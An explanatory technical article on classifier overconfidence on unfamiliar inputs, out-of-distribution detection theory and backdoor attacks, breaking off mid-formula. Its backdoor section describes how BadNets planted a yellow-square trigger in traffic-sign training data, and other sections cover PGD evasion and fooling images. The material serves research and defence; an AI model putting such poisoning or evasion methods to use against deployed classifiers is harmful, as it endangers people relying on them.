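# Overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs and backdoor triggers in deep networks

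## Classifiers, confidence and the two kinds of attack

Deep neural networks that sort inputs into classes have two weaknesses an attacker can use. They often give confident answers on inputs unlike anything in their training data, for instance by labelling a photograph of rocks as a baseball. They can also carry a backdoor (or Trojan), a planted rule that makes the network misbehave when the input contains a trigger such as a sticker, a phrase or a pattern of pixels. Both weaknesses matter most where software acts on a network's answer before a person checks it, as in driving or filtering malicious network traffic.

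Researchers were fooling the simple classifiers in spam filters by 2004, according to a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by the US standards institute NIST (2025). They fooled deep image networks in 2013, and the first backdoored deep networks appeared in 2017.

### From scores to probabilities

A classifier returns one class from a fixed list. For each class its last layer produces a raw score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one. With K classes and logits z₁ to z_K, the probability of class k is

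p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

Suppose a classifier for cats, dogs and horses gives a photograph the logits 4, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3, so the softmax probabilities are about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. The classifier predicts "cat". Its confidence, the largest of these probabilities, is 0.94. The margin of the cat class, its logit minus the largest other logit, is 3.

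No output of this formula means "none of these". The three numbers must sum to one whatever the photograph shows, so the confidence cannot fall below one third. Softmax also depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of −6, −9 and −10 give the same 0.94 as before, although all three scores are now low, which might have indicated that the picture fits no class. Confidence can even rise without new evidence for the winning class. Logits of 1, 1 and 0 give the first class a probability of 0.42, and lowering the other two to −2 and −3 raises it to 0.94.

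In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, Bendale and Boult (2015) blamed this closed list for much of the trouble with unfamiliar images and considered two obvious fixes. One is to train an extra "other" class, but this covers only the kinds of irrelevant image the developer thought to collect, and nobody can collect examples of everything. The other is to reject any answer whose confidence falls below a threshold. They argued that a threshold rejects uncertain inputs, not necessarily unknown ones, and that only a small fraction of unknown inputs come out uncertain. In their experiments, thresholding helped somewhat but did not stop images built to fool the network.

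### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

An in-distribution input comes from the same source as the training data, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different one. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found that earlier papers had not formally defined OOD, and gave a definition in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for methods that detect OOD inputs. Roughly, a distribution is OOD if nearly all its probability lies where the training distribution has almost none. For an animal classifier, a picture of a car is OOD, but a blurry picture of a dog counts as in-distribution by their convention because "dog" is one of its classes.

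OOD inputs vary in how much they differ from the training data. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as airplane, bird and truck. For a classifier trained on it, a photograph of an apple is near-OOD because the object is new but the type of picture is the same. A handwritten digit is far-OOD because it differs both in meaning and in low-level features such as colour and texture. The line is harder to draw for ImageNet, which has 1,000 varied classes. Zhang and colleagues grouped the ImageNet test sets by how much difficulty existing detectors had with them, so "near" partly means "hard to detect" in that case.

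An OOD detector gives each input a score and rejects the input if the score falls on the wrong side of a threshold. Two measures of its quality recur in the literature:

- **AUROC** is the chance that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, which is how *OpenOOD* (2022), the benchmark's first version, explains it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The measure needs no choice of threshold, and it serves equally for backdoor detectors, where each case is a whole model.
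- **FPR95** fixes the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs, then counts the share of OOD inputs that it wrongly accepts. An FPR95 of 40% means that 40 in every 100 unfamiliar inputs get through, while the detector turns away 5 in every 100 ordinary ones.

Papers differ in which group they call positive. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) treats in-distribution inputs as positive, which gives FPR95 as just defined. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of in-distribution inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. Switching conventions and reversing the score leaves AUROC unchanged but changes FPR95, so FPR95 figures from the two conventions are not comparable.

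### Calibration is a separate question

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80 of 100 answers given with confidence 0.8 should be correct. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. To compute it, we group predictions into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions.

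*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) is the best-known study of the problem, though it is now mostly out of date as a description of current models. It found that the deep networks of the time were markedly overconfident, while older, smaller ones had not been. A 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, the hundred-class version of CIFAR-10, had a calibration error of 16.5%. Temperature scaling, a very simple correction, cut this to 1.3%. It divides every logit by one number T before the softmax step, and the developer picks T to fit a held-out set of labelled examples. With T = 2, the logits 4, 1 and 0 become 2, 0.5 and 0, and the confidence drops from 0.94 to 0.74 while the answer stays "cat".

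In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested several newer image models on ImageNet and found them underconfident, rather than overconfident, on familiar data. Temperature scaling again worked well on this data, reducing the calibration error of one model, ConvNeXt, from 0.094 to 0.016. On heavily corrupted versions of the same images, it could make calibration worse. At the worst level of corruption, it raised the error of another model, EVA, by 0.034. Corruption generally raised confidence relative to accuracy in both old and new models, though much less in the new ones.

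Those corrupted images still belonged to known classes, whereas a truly OOD image belongs to none of them. Every available answer is then wrong, and ordinary calibration would require a confidence of zero, which softmax cannot produce. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues limited their claim by assuming that training, validation and test data all came from one distribution. Good calibration on familiar data is therefore no evidence that a network will be less confident on unfamiliar data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that ReLU networks, a very common type, become almost certain of some class far enough from the training data in nearly every direction. A single temperature chosen on familiar images softens predictions on familiar and unfamiliar images alike, and it is not fitted to tell them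 apart.

### Attacks after training and attacks before it

In an evasion attack, the model is already trained, and the attacker changes or chooses an input so that the model gives a wrong answer. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker computes how a small change in each pixel would affect the model's output, shifts all the pixels in the direction that helps the attack, and brings the result back within a limit on the total change, such as a maximum shift per pixel. The attacker repeats these steps, often dozens of times. The starting point is usually an ordinary image. If the attacker starts from an OOD input instead, and a slight alteration makes the classifier confidently assign it a class the attacker chose, the result is an OOD adversarial example.

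PGD needs the model's gradients, which an attacker with full knowledge of the model (a white-box attacker) can compute. A black-box attacker can only query the model and see its outputs, but NIST reports that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. A black-box attacker can also train a substitute model, attack it, and use the resulting inputs against the original model. An adaptive attack is designed around the particular defence in place.

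*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (2017) describes an evasion attack on a road sign classifier. The classifier was honestly trained and had 95.7% test accuracy. The researchers altered the surface of a stop sign, and the classifier reported a speed limit of 80 from 12 of 15 combinations of distance and angle. The attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs that get the output the attacker wants, was therefore 80%. At 40 feet, straight on, the classifier's confidence was 0.99.

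Data poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker adds or alters training examples to change what the model learns. Some poisoning ruins the model's accuracy, which a developer will usually notice. A backdoor changes the model's behaviour only when the input contains a trigger. NIST calls backdoor attacks the only ones in the literature that require control of both training and test data, since someone has to plant the rule and later present the trigger, though it notes that control of the training code can replace control over the data.

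### A backdoored traffic-sign classifier

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a backdoor into a classifier of US road signs. They started with a standard object-detection network and a dataset of 8,612 photographs in three classes: stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They copied stop-sign images and pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto each sign. They then labelled the copies "speed limit" and added them to the training set.

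Training then adjusts the weights as usual to reduce the error over all the labelled examples. To fit these examples, the network has to learn both that a plain stop sign is a stop sign and that a stop sign with a yellow square is a speed-limit sign. "Speed limit" is the target class, the one the attacker wants the network to assign to inputs containing the trigger.

The finished model looked normal. Its clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on inputs without a trigger, averaged 89.3%, against 90.0% for an honestly trained version. When the yellow square was present, it classified 90.3% of stop signs as speed-limit signs. Accuracy fell more on clean speed-limit signs, from 88.3% to 82.9%, but a customer who receives only the backdoored model has no honestly trained version to compare it with. Gu and colleagues also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note stuck on it,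 and the model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. One photograph cannot establish a success rate, but it shows that a trigger pasted on digitally can also work as a physical piece of paper.

In the evasion study, the researchers had to search for stop sign markings that happened to fool a network that had not been tampered with. A backdoor attacker picks the trigger first and trains the network to respond to it, so the trigger can be a mark that no passer-by would find odd.

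Definitions of a backdoor's attack success rate differ in which test inputs they include. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, measure the rate on triggered inputs from every class except the target. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, write the formula over the whole test set. With that formula and ten equally common classes, a perfect classifier with no backdoor would score 10%, because it correctly assigns the target class to the images that belong to it.

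### Who the attacker is and what the defender holds

The attacker may be a data contributor, whose images or text end up in another party's training set and who therefore has partial control. Some contributors can also set the labels, while others supply only the examples and must leave the labelling to the trainer, which is called a clean-label attack. An outsourced trainer has full control, because the customer sends the design of a network and gets back weights, and the trainer can alter the data, the labels or the training procedure. A model supplier publishes a ready-made network for others to download and adapt, and can edit its weights directly. Abbasi and colleagues add a rarer case, in which attackers flip individual bits in the memory of the machine that runs the model.

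Defenders differ just as much in what they can access. A defender who has the training data can search it for poisoned examples. One who has only the weights can try weight analysis, which looks for signs of a backdoor in the parameters without running any inputs. A few clean samples let a defender check clean accuracy and attempt some repairs. They also help with trigger inversion, a search for the small input change that would act as a trigger. A defender with only query access can send inputs and observe the outputs.

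The training data is often unavailable, because many organisations get their models from vendors or public repositories and know little or nothing about how they were trained. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a research programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, gives this as the reason the programme concentrated on inspecting finished models.

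### What an ordinary test set leaves out

Developers normally judge a classifier by its accuracy on a held-out test set, which consists of labelled examples from the same source as the training data but not used in training. This set contains no OOD inputs or triggers, so two networks can give the same output for every image in it and still behave quite differently on a handwritten digit or a stop sign with a yellow square. In the outsourcing scenario of Gu and colleagues, the customer accepts any model whose accuracy on held-out data reaches an agreed target. The backdoored sign classifier would have met any target up to 89.3%.

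The first gap is easier to narrow than the second. A developer can gather images from other datasets and measure confidence, AUROC and FPR95 on them, although the results hold only for the kinds of unfamiliar input the developer thought to include. Measuring a backdoor's success rate requires the trigger, which the attacker keeps secret. A defender cannot feasibly try every possible trigger, because a patch of three by three pixels in 24-bit colour can take about 10⁶⁵ forms, even before counting its possible positions in the image. The defender has to work out the trigger from the model or find the backdoor without it.

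## Proofs about confidence far from the training data

Hein and colleagues proved that a ReLU network assigns almost full confidence to some class far enough from its training data in nearly every direction. The proof is short and uses only the geometry of the function the network computes, so the result holds regardless of what the network learned or how well.

### Why a ReLU network is piecewise affine

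A hidden unit in a ReLU network computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, then applies the rectified linear unit, max(0, t). A positive sum passes through unchanged and a negative one becomes zero, so the unit is either on or off. Suppose we fix which units are on. The network then does nothing except multiply by fixed weights and add constants, and a chain of such steps collapses into a single one:

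f(x) = Vx + a.

Here f(x) is the list of logits, V is a matrix with one row per class, and a is a vector with one constant per class. A function of this form is affine.

As the input moves, hidden units switch on and off, which changes V and a. For example, the function 2·max(0, x − 1) − max(0, x − 3) has three straight pieces: 0 up to x = 1, 2x − 2 from there to x = 3, and x + 1 after that. With many input dimensions, each piece covers a region with flat sides. Each hidden unit contributes one linear inequality (its sum is positive, or it is not), and the inputs that satisfy all the inequalities for one on-off pattern form a region.

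The proof relies on these regions being finite in number and convex. Their number is finite because N units have at most 2^N on-off patterns, and convexity means that the straight segment between any two points in a region stays inside it. Convolutions, residual connections and average pooling are linear operations, and max pooling and leaky ReLU are piecewise affine, so networks that use them are also piecewise affine. The result therefore covers most of the image classifiers in use when Hein and colleagues wrote.

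### The proof

For any input x, the points αx trace a ray from the origin through x as the number α grows from zero.

The ray eventually enters one region and never leaves it. Each region is convex, so if the ray is in a region at α = 3 and again at α = 7, it is also in that region at every point between them. The ray therefore cannot leave a region and come back, and each region covers at most one unbroken stretch of it. There are finitely many regions, and a finite number of stretches of finite length cannot cover an infinitely long ray, so one stretch must be infinitely long.

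In that last region the logits are affine. If v_k is the row of V for class k, the logit of class k along the ray is

f_k(αx) = α⟨v_k, x⟩ + a_k,

where ⟨v_k, x⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. Each logit is a straight line in α with slope ⟨v_k, x⟩. Let k* be the class with the largest slope. Its lead over any other class l is α(⟨v_k*, x⟩ − ⟨v_l, x⟩) + a_k* − a_l, which grows without limit, whatever the constants are.

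Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by exp(f_k*) gives the probability of class k* as

p_k* = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(f_l − f_k*)),

with the sum over all the other classes. Every exponent tends to minus infinity, so every term in the sum tends to zero and the probability tends to 1.

The argument requires a single largest slope. Two different rows v_l and v_m give the same slope only if ⟨v_l − v_m, x⟩ = 0. The inputs that satisfy this equation form a hyperplane, which has zero volume, so the theorem holds for almost every x. Two identical rows would tie for every x. If they also had the largest slope, their logits would stay a fixed distance apart and neither class's confidence could approach 1. The theorem therefore assumes that no region has two identical rows in V.

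Hein and colleagues considered this a very weak condition. It would fail, for instance, if every unit in the last hidden layer were off throughout a region, because the logits would then be constant there. A developer might want to make the condition fail in all the outermost regions, but Hein and colleagues knew of no way to train a network to do so.

### A worked example, and why temperature does not help

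Suppose a classifier has one input number x and two classes, with logits max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and its training examples all lie between −2 and 2. For positive x the logits are x and 0, so the confidence is 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). This is 0.88 at x = 2, the edge of the training range, 0.993 at x = 5 and 0.99995 at x = 10. The confidence is therefore higher outside the training range than anywhere inside it.

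Temperature scaling with T = 2 lowers the confidence at x = 10 to 0.993, but at x = 20 it is back to 0.99995. With T = 100, an input would have to be 100 times as far out to reach the same confidence as without scaling. The same holds for any ReLU network, since dividing the logits by T divides all the slopes by T and leaves their order unchanged. Rejecting low-confidence inputs does not help either, because inputs far from the training data have high confidence.

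### How far out is far?

The theorem does not give the distance from the training data at which confidence becomes high. To measure it, Hein and colleagues made images of uniform random noise, multiplied every pixel value by a growing factor, and recorded the smallest factor at which a trained network reached 99.9% confidence. They repeated this 10,000 times for networks trained on each of four datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They also tested networks trained to be less confident on noise. In another test, they clipped the scaled images back to the valid pixel range and counted how many still received more than 95% confidence.

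| Training data | Median factor, ordinary network | Median factor, special training | Over 95% confidence after clipping, ordinary | Over 95% confidence after clipping, special |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 3.0 × 10¹⁵ | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 49.8 | 99.9% | 50.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 45.3 | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 99.8% | 0.0% |

Every network reached 99.9% confidence when the input was scaled by a large enough factor, as the theorem predicts. Special training usually raised the required factor, to an extremely large value for MNIST but not at all for CIFAR-100. It could not prevent the overconfidence entirely, because the specially trained networks are still ReLU networks and the theorem still applies to them.

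The clipped images are valid images, and the theorem makes no prediction about them. At a factor of 8.1, clipping sets about 88% of the pixel values to their maximum, which leaves a nearly white picture with darker and coloured specks. Ordinary networks were almost always confident about such pictures. Special training mostly eliminated this overconfidence, even for CIFAR-100, where it did not help on the unclipped images.

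### Networks that measure distance

Not every classifier has this problem. A radial basis function (RBF) network computes its logits from the distances between the input and the N training examples x_1 to x_N:

f_k(x) = Σ α_kl exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²).

Each training example adds to or subtracts from each logit with a learned weight α_kl, and its influence decays with distance at a rate set by γ. Far from all the training examples, every logit is close to zero, so the class probabilities are nearly equal.

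Hein and colleagues made this exact. Let r be the distance from x to the nearest training example, K the number of classes, and A the largest value, over all pairs of classes, of the summed absolute differences between their weights. If

r² ≥ (1/γ) · log(A / log(1 + Kε)),

then every class has a probability within ε of 1/K. The proof bounds the gap between any two logits by A·exp(−γr²), which the condition on r makes no larger than log(1 + Kε). With γ = 1, A = 10 and ten classes, a distance of about 2.2 is enough to keep every probability between 0.09 and 0.11.

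The logit gaps of a ReLU network grow with distance from the training data, while those of an RBF network shrink. The theorem shows that a classifier can have low confidence far from the data. Hein and colleagues called obtaining a similar result for a class of neural networks a very important open problem, and later researchers have tried to achieve part of it by changing only the last layer.

### Averaging over many possible last layers

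Ordinary training produces one value for each weight. A Bayesian method keeps a probability distribution over the weights and averages the predictions they give. Predictions from different plausible weights mostly agree near the training data, but far from it, small differences in the weights produce large differences in the predictions, so the average should become less certain.

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, proved a version of this for classifiers with two classes. They put a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ over the last layer's weights only. If φ is the vector of features that reaches this layer, a standard approximation gives the confidence as σ(|z|), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)) and

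z = ⟨μ, φ⟩ / √(1 + (π/8)·φᵀΣφ).

An ordinary network has only the numerator, which grows in proportion to φ. The denominator now grows in proportion too, so z levels off instead of running to infinity. In the limit the confidence is at most

σ(‖μ‖ / √((π/8)·λ)),

where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, meaning the variance of the weights in the direction where they are least uncertain.

This bound is always below 1, but it can be far above one half. In the worked example, the gap between the two logits is a weight of 1 multiplied by x. If that weight instead has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, the confidence never exceeds 0.83, however large x gets. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the limit is 0.9999999. A network with very little uncertainty in its weights can therefore satisfy the theorem and still be overconfident in practice.

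A developer can widen the distribution, but this also lowers confidence on ordinary inputs. Kristiadi and colleagues chose the width by looking for high confidence on validation images and low confidence on noise. They obtained the Gaussian by a Laplace approximation, which centres it on the weights of a trained network and estimates its spread from the curvature of the loss. The method needs no retraining and, under the approximation above, leaves the two-class decisions unchanged.

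One experiment on a two-class version of CIFAR-10 used noise images with pixel values multiplied by 100. A Bayesian last layer cut the average confidence on these images from 98.9% to 50.6% and raised AUROC from 0.11 to 0.995. Temperature scaling left the confidence at 97.6%.

The paper has no theorem for more than two classes, only experiments with noise multiplied by 2,000. The last-layer method lowered average confidence from 98.7% to 17.4% for ten-class CIFAR-10, but only from 100.0% to 99.9% for MNIST, where AUROC was 0.096. An approximation over all the layers lowered the MNIST figure to 55.6%, but it took 151 seconds to make predictions for the CIFAR-10 test set, compared with 1.7 seconds for the last-layer method. The last-layer method was therefore insufficient in one of the four multi-class cases tested.

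The gain on real photographs was also small. The last-layer method raised the CIFAR-10 network's AUROC for distinguishing CIFAR-10 test images from photographs of house numbers from 0.958 to 0.964. The method mostly corrects overconfidence on inputs very far from the training data, and the house numbers are not that far away.

### An extra class that outgrows the others

In *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2023) changed the architecture instead. They added a "none of these" class and computed its logit from the squares of the last-layer features, with weights forced to be positive. The ordinary logits grow at most in proportion to the features, so the new logit, which grows with the squares of the features, must eventually exceed them.

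Their general theorem states that in any network with this extra class, the probability of an original class cannot tend to 1 along any ray. For ReLU networks, they also proved that the extra class wins in the limit for almost every direction, under the same condition on identical rows, now applied to the features. An ordinary "none" class, whose logit is affine like the others, has no such guarantee, because another class may have a larger slope.

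This guarantee also applies only in the limit. If the worked example is given an extra logit of 0.1x² − 3, the three logits at x = 20 are 20, 0 and 37, and the extra class wins easily. At x = 10 they are 10, 0 and 7, and the classifier still gives the first class a probability of 0.95. The extra class takes over only at about x = 12.4, six times as far out as the edge of the training data. In a real network, the crossover point depends on training. Rashid and colleagues trained with a separate collection of 300,000 varied images as examples of "none".

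They tested the method, which they named PreLoad, on two kinds of input. For the far-away test they scaled noise by a factor of 10,000. PreLoad had an FPR95 of 0% for all five training sets, while standard networks accepted between 99.4% and 100% of the scaled noise. The other test averaged over six sets of valid images, including photographs, clothing and noise. For networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, the FPR95 figures were:

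| Method | Far-away noise | Valid OOD images |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 100.0% | 51.1% |
| Gaussian mixture fitted to the features | 0.0% | 38.0% |
| Ordinary "none" class | 20.0% | 5.7% |
| PreLoad | 0.0% | 6.0% |

The ordinary "none" class did as well as PreLoad on valid images but failed on far-away noise in some runs. The squared term therefore seems to explain PreLoad's success on far-away noise, while the extra class and its training images seem to explain its success on valid images. The mixture model was perfect on far-away noise but still let through more than a third of the valid OOD images, so a proof about far-away inputs is poor evidence of performance on nearer ones.

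### Real photographs lie within bounds

Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum. If they run from 0 to 1, multiplying a photograph that has a fully bright pixel by any factor above 1 produces an invalid image. Hein and colleagues noted that, for this reason, the limit theorem does not directly apply to images. The theorem cannot explain why a classifier labels a photograph of rocks as a baseball, and neither the Bayesian bound nor the squared logit rules out that error.

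Papers often illustrate overconfidence with a two-dimensional plot in which confidence rises towards the edges. In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) questioned whether such plots represent image classifiers well. Magnifying a training example is the most obvious way to make an outlier in two dimensions, but it is an odd way in image classification, since a digit with brighter ink is still the same digit. They also argued that a deep network filters its input for features of the known classes, which a network with two inputs has little scope to do. Unfamiliar images often produce weak or unusual combinations of these features, which lowers confidence. In diagnostic experiments, they attributed 4.2 points of lost AUROC to high or ambiguous softmax confidence and 7.4 points to familiar and unfamiliar images sharing the same final-layer features.

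The scaling theorem applies more directly to inputs with no natural upper limit, such as the number of bytes in a network connection, unless the developer caps or rescales them before they reach the classifier.

The theorem also does not apply to every architecture. Most transformers, the type of network behind current language models and many image models, use layer normalisation, which rescales the features of each input to a standard size. Rashid and colleagues pointed out that logits computed after this step remain bounded, so confidence cannot tend to 1 as the input moves away from the training data. Batch normalisation, common in older image networks, does not bound the logits in this way, because it takes its scale from the training data and applies it unchanged to a far-away input. Bounded logits can still produce high confidence. If the top logit in a ten-class network can exceed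 every other logit by 10, confidence can reach 0.9996.

### Can a detector be learned at all?

If confidence is unreliable, a developer might train a separate rule to reject unfamiliar inputs. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked when this can work for any learning algorithm. The algorithm receives examples from the in-distribution only. At test time a share α of the inputs is OOD, and the error is

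(1 − α) × (error on in-distribution inputs) + α × (error on OOD inputs).

Fang and colleagues call out-of-distribution detection learnable if, as the number of training examples grows, the algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest its available rules allow, at a guaranteed rate for every pair of distributions under consideration. Errors on in-distribution inputs include assigning the wrong class and wrongly rejecting the input.

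If the distributions are unrestricted, detection is not learnable for any set of rules that allows a real choice between accepting and rejecting, because in-distribution and OOD inputs can overlap. Suppose half of the in-distribution inputs and half of the OOD inputs are indistinguishable from each other. Accepting these shared inputs gives an error of α/2, and rejecting them gives an error of (1 − α)/2. The better choice depends on whether α is above or below one half, and the training data contain no information about α.

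Ruling out overlap is not enough to make detection learnable. Fang and colleagues proved that, for fully connected ReLU networks and for detectors that threshold the softmax confidence of such networks, some architecture makes detection learnable across all non-overlapping pairs if and only if the set of possible inputs is finite. Digital images do form a finite set, but there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible images of CIFAR size. In the simplest case, with one known class, Fang and colleagues showed that learnability requires the available rules to include almost every possible way of dividing the inputs into accepted and rejected ones, and no practical network could represent all of those rules for images of this size.

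Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, gave a simpler reason for the impossibility. Any finite sample is consistent with infinitely many pairs of ordinary and OOD distributions, and an unseen input may be ordinary under one pair and OOD under another. Accepting such inputs risks a large OOD error, and rejecting them all means rejecting ordinary inputs that did not occur in training. Garov and Chaudhuri proved that when half of the test inputs are OOD, any choice of algorithm and rules has an expected error of at least 25% on some non-overlapping pair, compared with 50% for guessing.

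Their counterexample also disproved Fang and colleagues' conjecture that OOD detection is learnable whenever a perfect rule exists and the set of rules is simple enough for ordinary supervised learning. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and each rule accepts all of them except one, so a perfect rule exists only if all OOD inputs are the same number. This set of rules is simple enough to meet the conjecture's condition, but a learner that sees only in-distribution numbers cannot tell which unseen number to reject.

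Detection becomes learnable when a known gap separates the two distributions. If every OOD input is more than a distance τ from every ordinary one, an algorithm can accept everything within τ of a training example. It never accepts an OOD input, and it wrongly rejects fewer ordinary inputs as examples accumulate. Fang and colleagues had already shown that a nearest-neighbour detector works in this far-OOD setting when the input space is closed and bounded and the known classes are themselves learnable. Garov and Chaudhuri showed that without the bound, the algorithm still succeeds eventually, but no fixed number of examples is enough for all distributions. Even with a bound, the number of examples needed may be impractical, because the number of balls of radius τ needed to fill a region grows exponentially with its dimension, and a small colour image has thousands of dimensions.

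Fang and colleagues left open the general question of whether detection is learnable for near-OOD inputs. Garov and Chaudhuri partly answered it for distributions that do not overlap but may touch. Detection is again learnable if the probability density of either distribution is smooth to a known degree. Such a density cannot jump from zero to a high value, so little of its probability lies right beside the other distribution. Requiring the ordinary inputs to form a convex region makes detection learnable only in one dimension.

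In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), an extended version of the earlier work, Fang and colleagues proved similar impossibility results for AUROC, a metric that does not depend on α. They concluded that one should not expect a single detector to work in every setting. In *How Out-of-Distribution Detection Learning Theory Enhances Transformer* (2024), Zhou, Ge and colleagues derived conditions on the data and the model under which transformers can learn detection given enough data. Their analysis also led them to a training method that generates synthetic outliers and penalises the network for misclassifying them. These positive results do not conflict with the impossibility theorems because they hold only under the stated conditions.

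These theorems concern the worst case over a large family of distributions, and detectors often do much better on benchmarks. Garov and Chaudhuri suggested that real data and the usual test sets may have helpful properties, such as a gap between familiar and unfamiliar images. Their suggestion is reasonable for inputs that arrive by accident, but an attacker can look for inputs inside the gap, where good benchmark results don't guarantee that a detector will work.

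## Measured confidence on unfamiliar inputs, and detectors of such inputs

The scaling theorem for ReLU networks does not predict how confident classifiers are on valid images, so researchers have had to measure their confidence on unfamiliar ones. The measured confidence depends heavily on whether the images come from another dataset or from a search for images that produce high confidence.

### Fooling images

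Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, looked for images that people would not recognise but that a network would label with near certainty. They called these fooling images. They attacked AlexNet, trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, and LeNet, trained on MNIST digits.

Their main tool was an evolutionary algorithm. For each class, it stored the image that had received the highest confidence so far. At each step it picked a stored image, altered it at random and ran the result through the network. If the new image scored higher for any class than the image stored for that class, it replaced the stored image. The algorithm needed only the network's outputs, not its gradients.

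In one style of image, every pixel could change independently, which gave pictures like television static. In the other, a small evolved network computed each pixel's colour from its position, which gave regular patterns with symmetry and repetition. LeNet's median confidence reached 99.99% within 200 generations for both styles. With static, AlexNet's median confidence was only 21.6% after 20,000 generations, although 45 of the 1,000 classes had an image that scored at least 99%. With patterns, its median was 88.1% after 5,000 generations, about the same as for natural photographs. Nguyen and colleagues also followed the gradient directly, which produced mostly unrecognisable images with 99.99% confidence.

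Many of the patterns made some sense once a person knew the label. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the "starfish" had orange on blue. An image needs only the features that distinguish a class from the others, not the rest of the object.

The images were partly specific to the network they were evolved on. Nguyen and colleagues evolved images on each of two copies of the ImageNet network, trained from different random starting weights. On average, the other copy gave the same label to 64% of the images, but both copies were more than 99% confident for only 6%. Averaging three different networks did not prevent the attack, as evolution still found images with at least 90% average confidence for 231 classes.

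Nguyen and colleagues then added fooling images to the training set as an extra class. This did not help on MNIST, where evolution still found images with 99.99% confidence after 15 rounds of retraining. On ImageNet, one round cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. However, the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures made with the same pattern generator into the extra class. It had learned to detect that generator's style, which would be little help against a different generator.

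### Ordinary unfamiliar images

Fooling images show that confident mistakes exist, but not how common they are. Hein and colleagues measured the average confidence of a network trained on CIFAR-10. It was 0.95 on CIFAR-10 test images, 0.80 on photographs of house numbers and 0.83 on noise. They made the noise by shuffling the pixels of training images or drawing pixels at random, then blurring the result and stretching its contrast.

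They also ran PGD on the noise for 200 steps to raise confidence, changing each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Average confidence rose to 1.00, although the images still looked nothing like the CIFAR-10 classes. Used as a detector, confidence had an AUROC of 0.85 for house numbers and 0.83 for plain noise, but only 0.035 for optimised noise. The last figure means that optimised noise received higher confidence than a real test photograph about 96% of the time.

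### Why high confidence can still reveal an unfamiliar input

A detector does not need low confidence on OOD inputs. It needs confidence to be lower on them than on familiar inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed the simplest possible score, the maximum softmax probability:

s(x) = max_k p_k(x).

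The detector uses the network's confidence as its score and rejects the input if the score falls below a threshold. It was tested on images, text and speech, and some of the results are below.

| Training data | Unfamiliar inputs | Mean confidence on them | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of scenes | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs of scenes | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| MNIST digits | Random noise | 0.91 | 0.90 |
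| MNIST digits | Printed characters | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| 15 newsgroup topics | 5 other topics | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Newspaper text, tagged by part of speech | Weblog text | 0.93 | 0.61 |

Although the digit classifier's average confidence on noise was 0.91, its confidence was higher on a real digit than on noise 90% of the time. For a model trained on newspaper text, confidence was much worse at detecting weblog text, which is similar in style.

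A detector with a high AUROC can still make many errors at a working threshold. In one later test of this score, on CIFAR-10 against small ImageNet pictures, the AUROC was 0.953 and the FPR95 was 34.7%. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still described the score as a general-purpose baseline that was not trivial to beat.

### Overlap in the last layer

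Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu wanted to know why confidence works as well as it does. The logit of class k, ignoring the constant, is

⟨w_k, φ⟩ = ‖w_k‖ · ‖φ‖ · cos θ_k,

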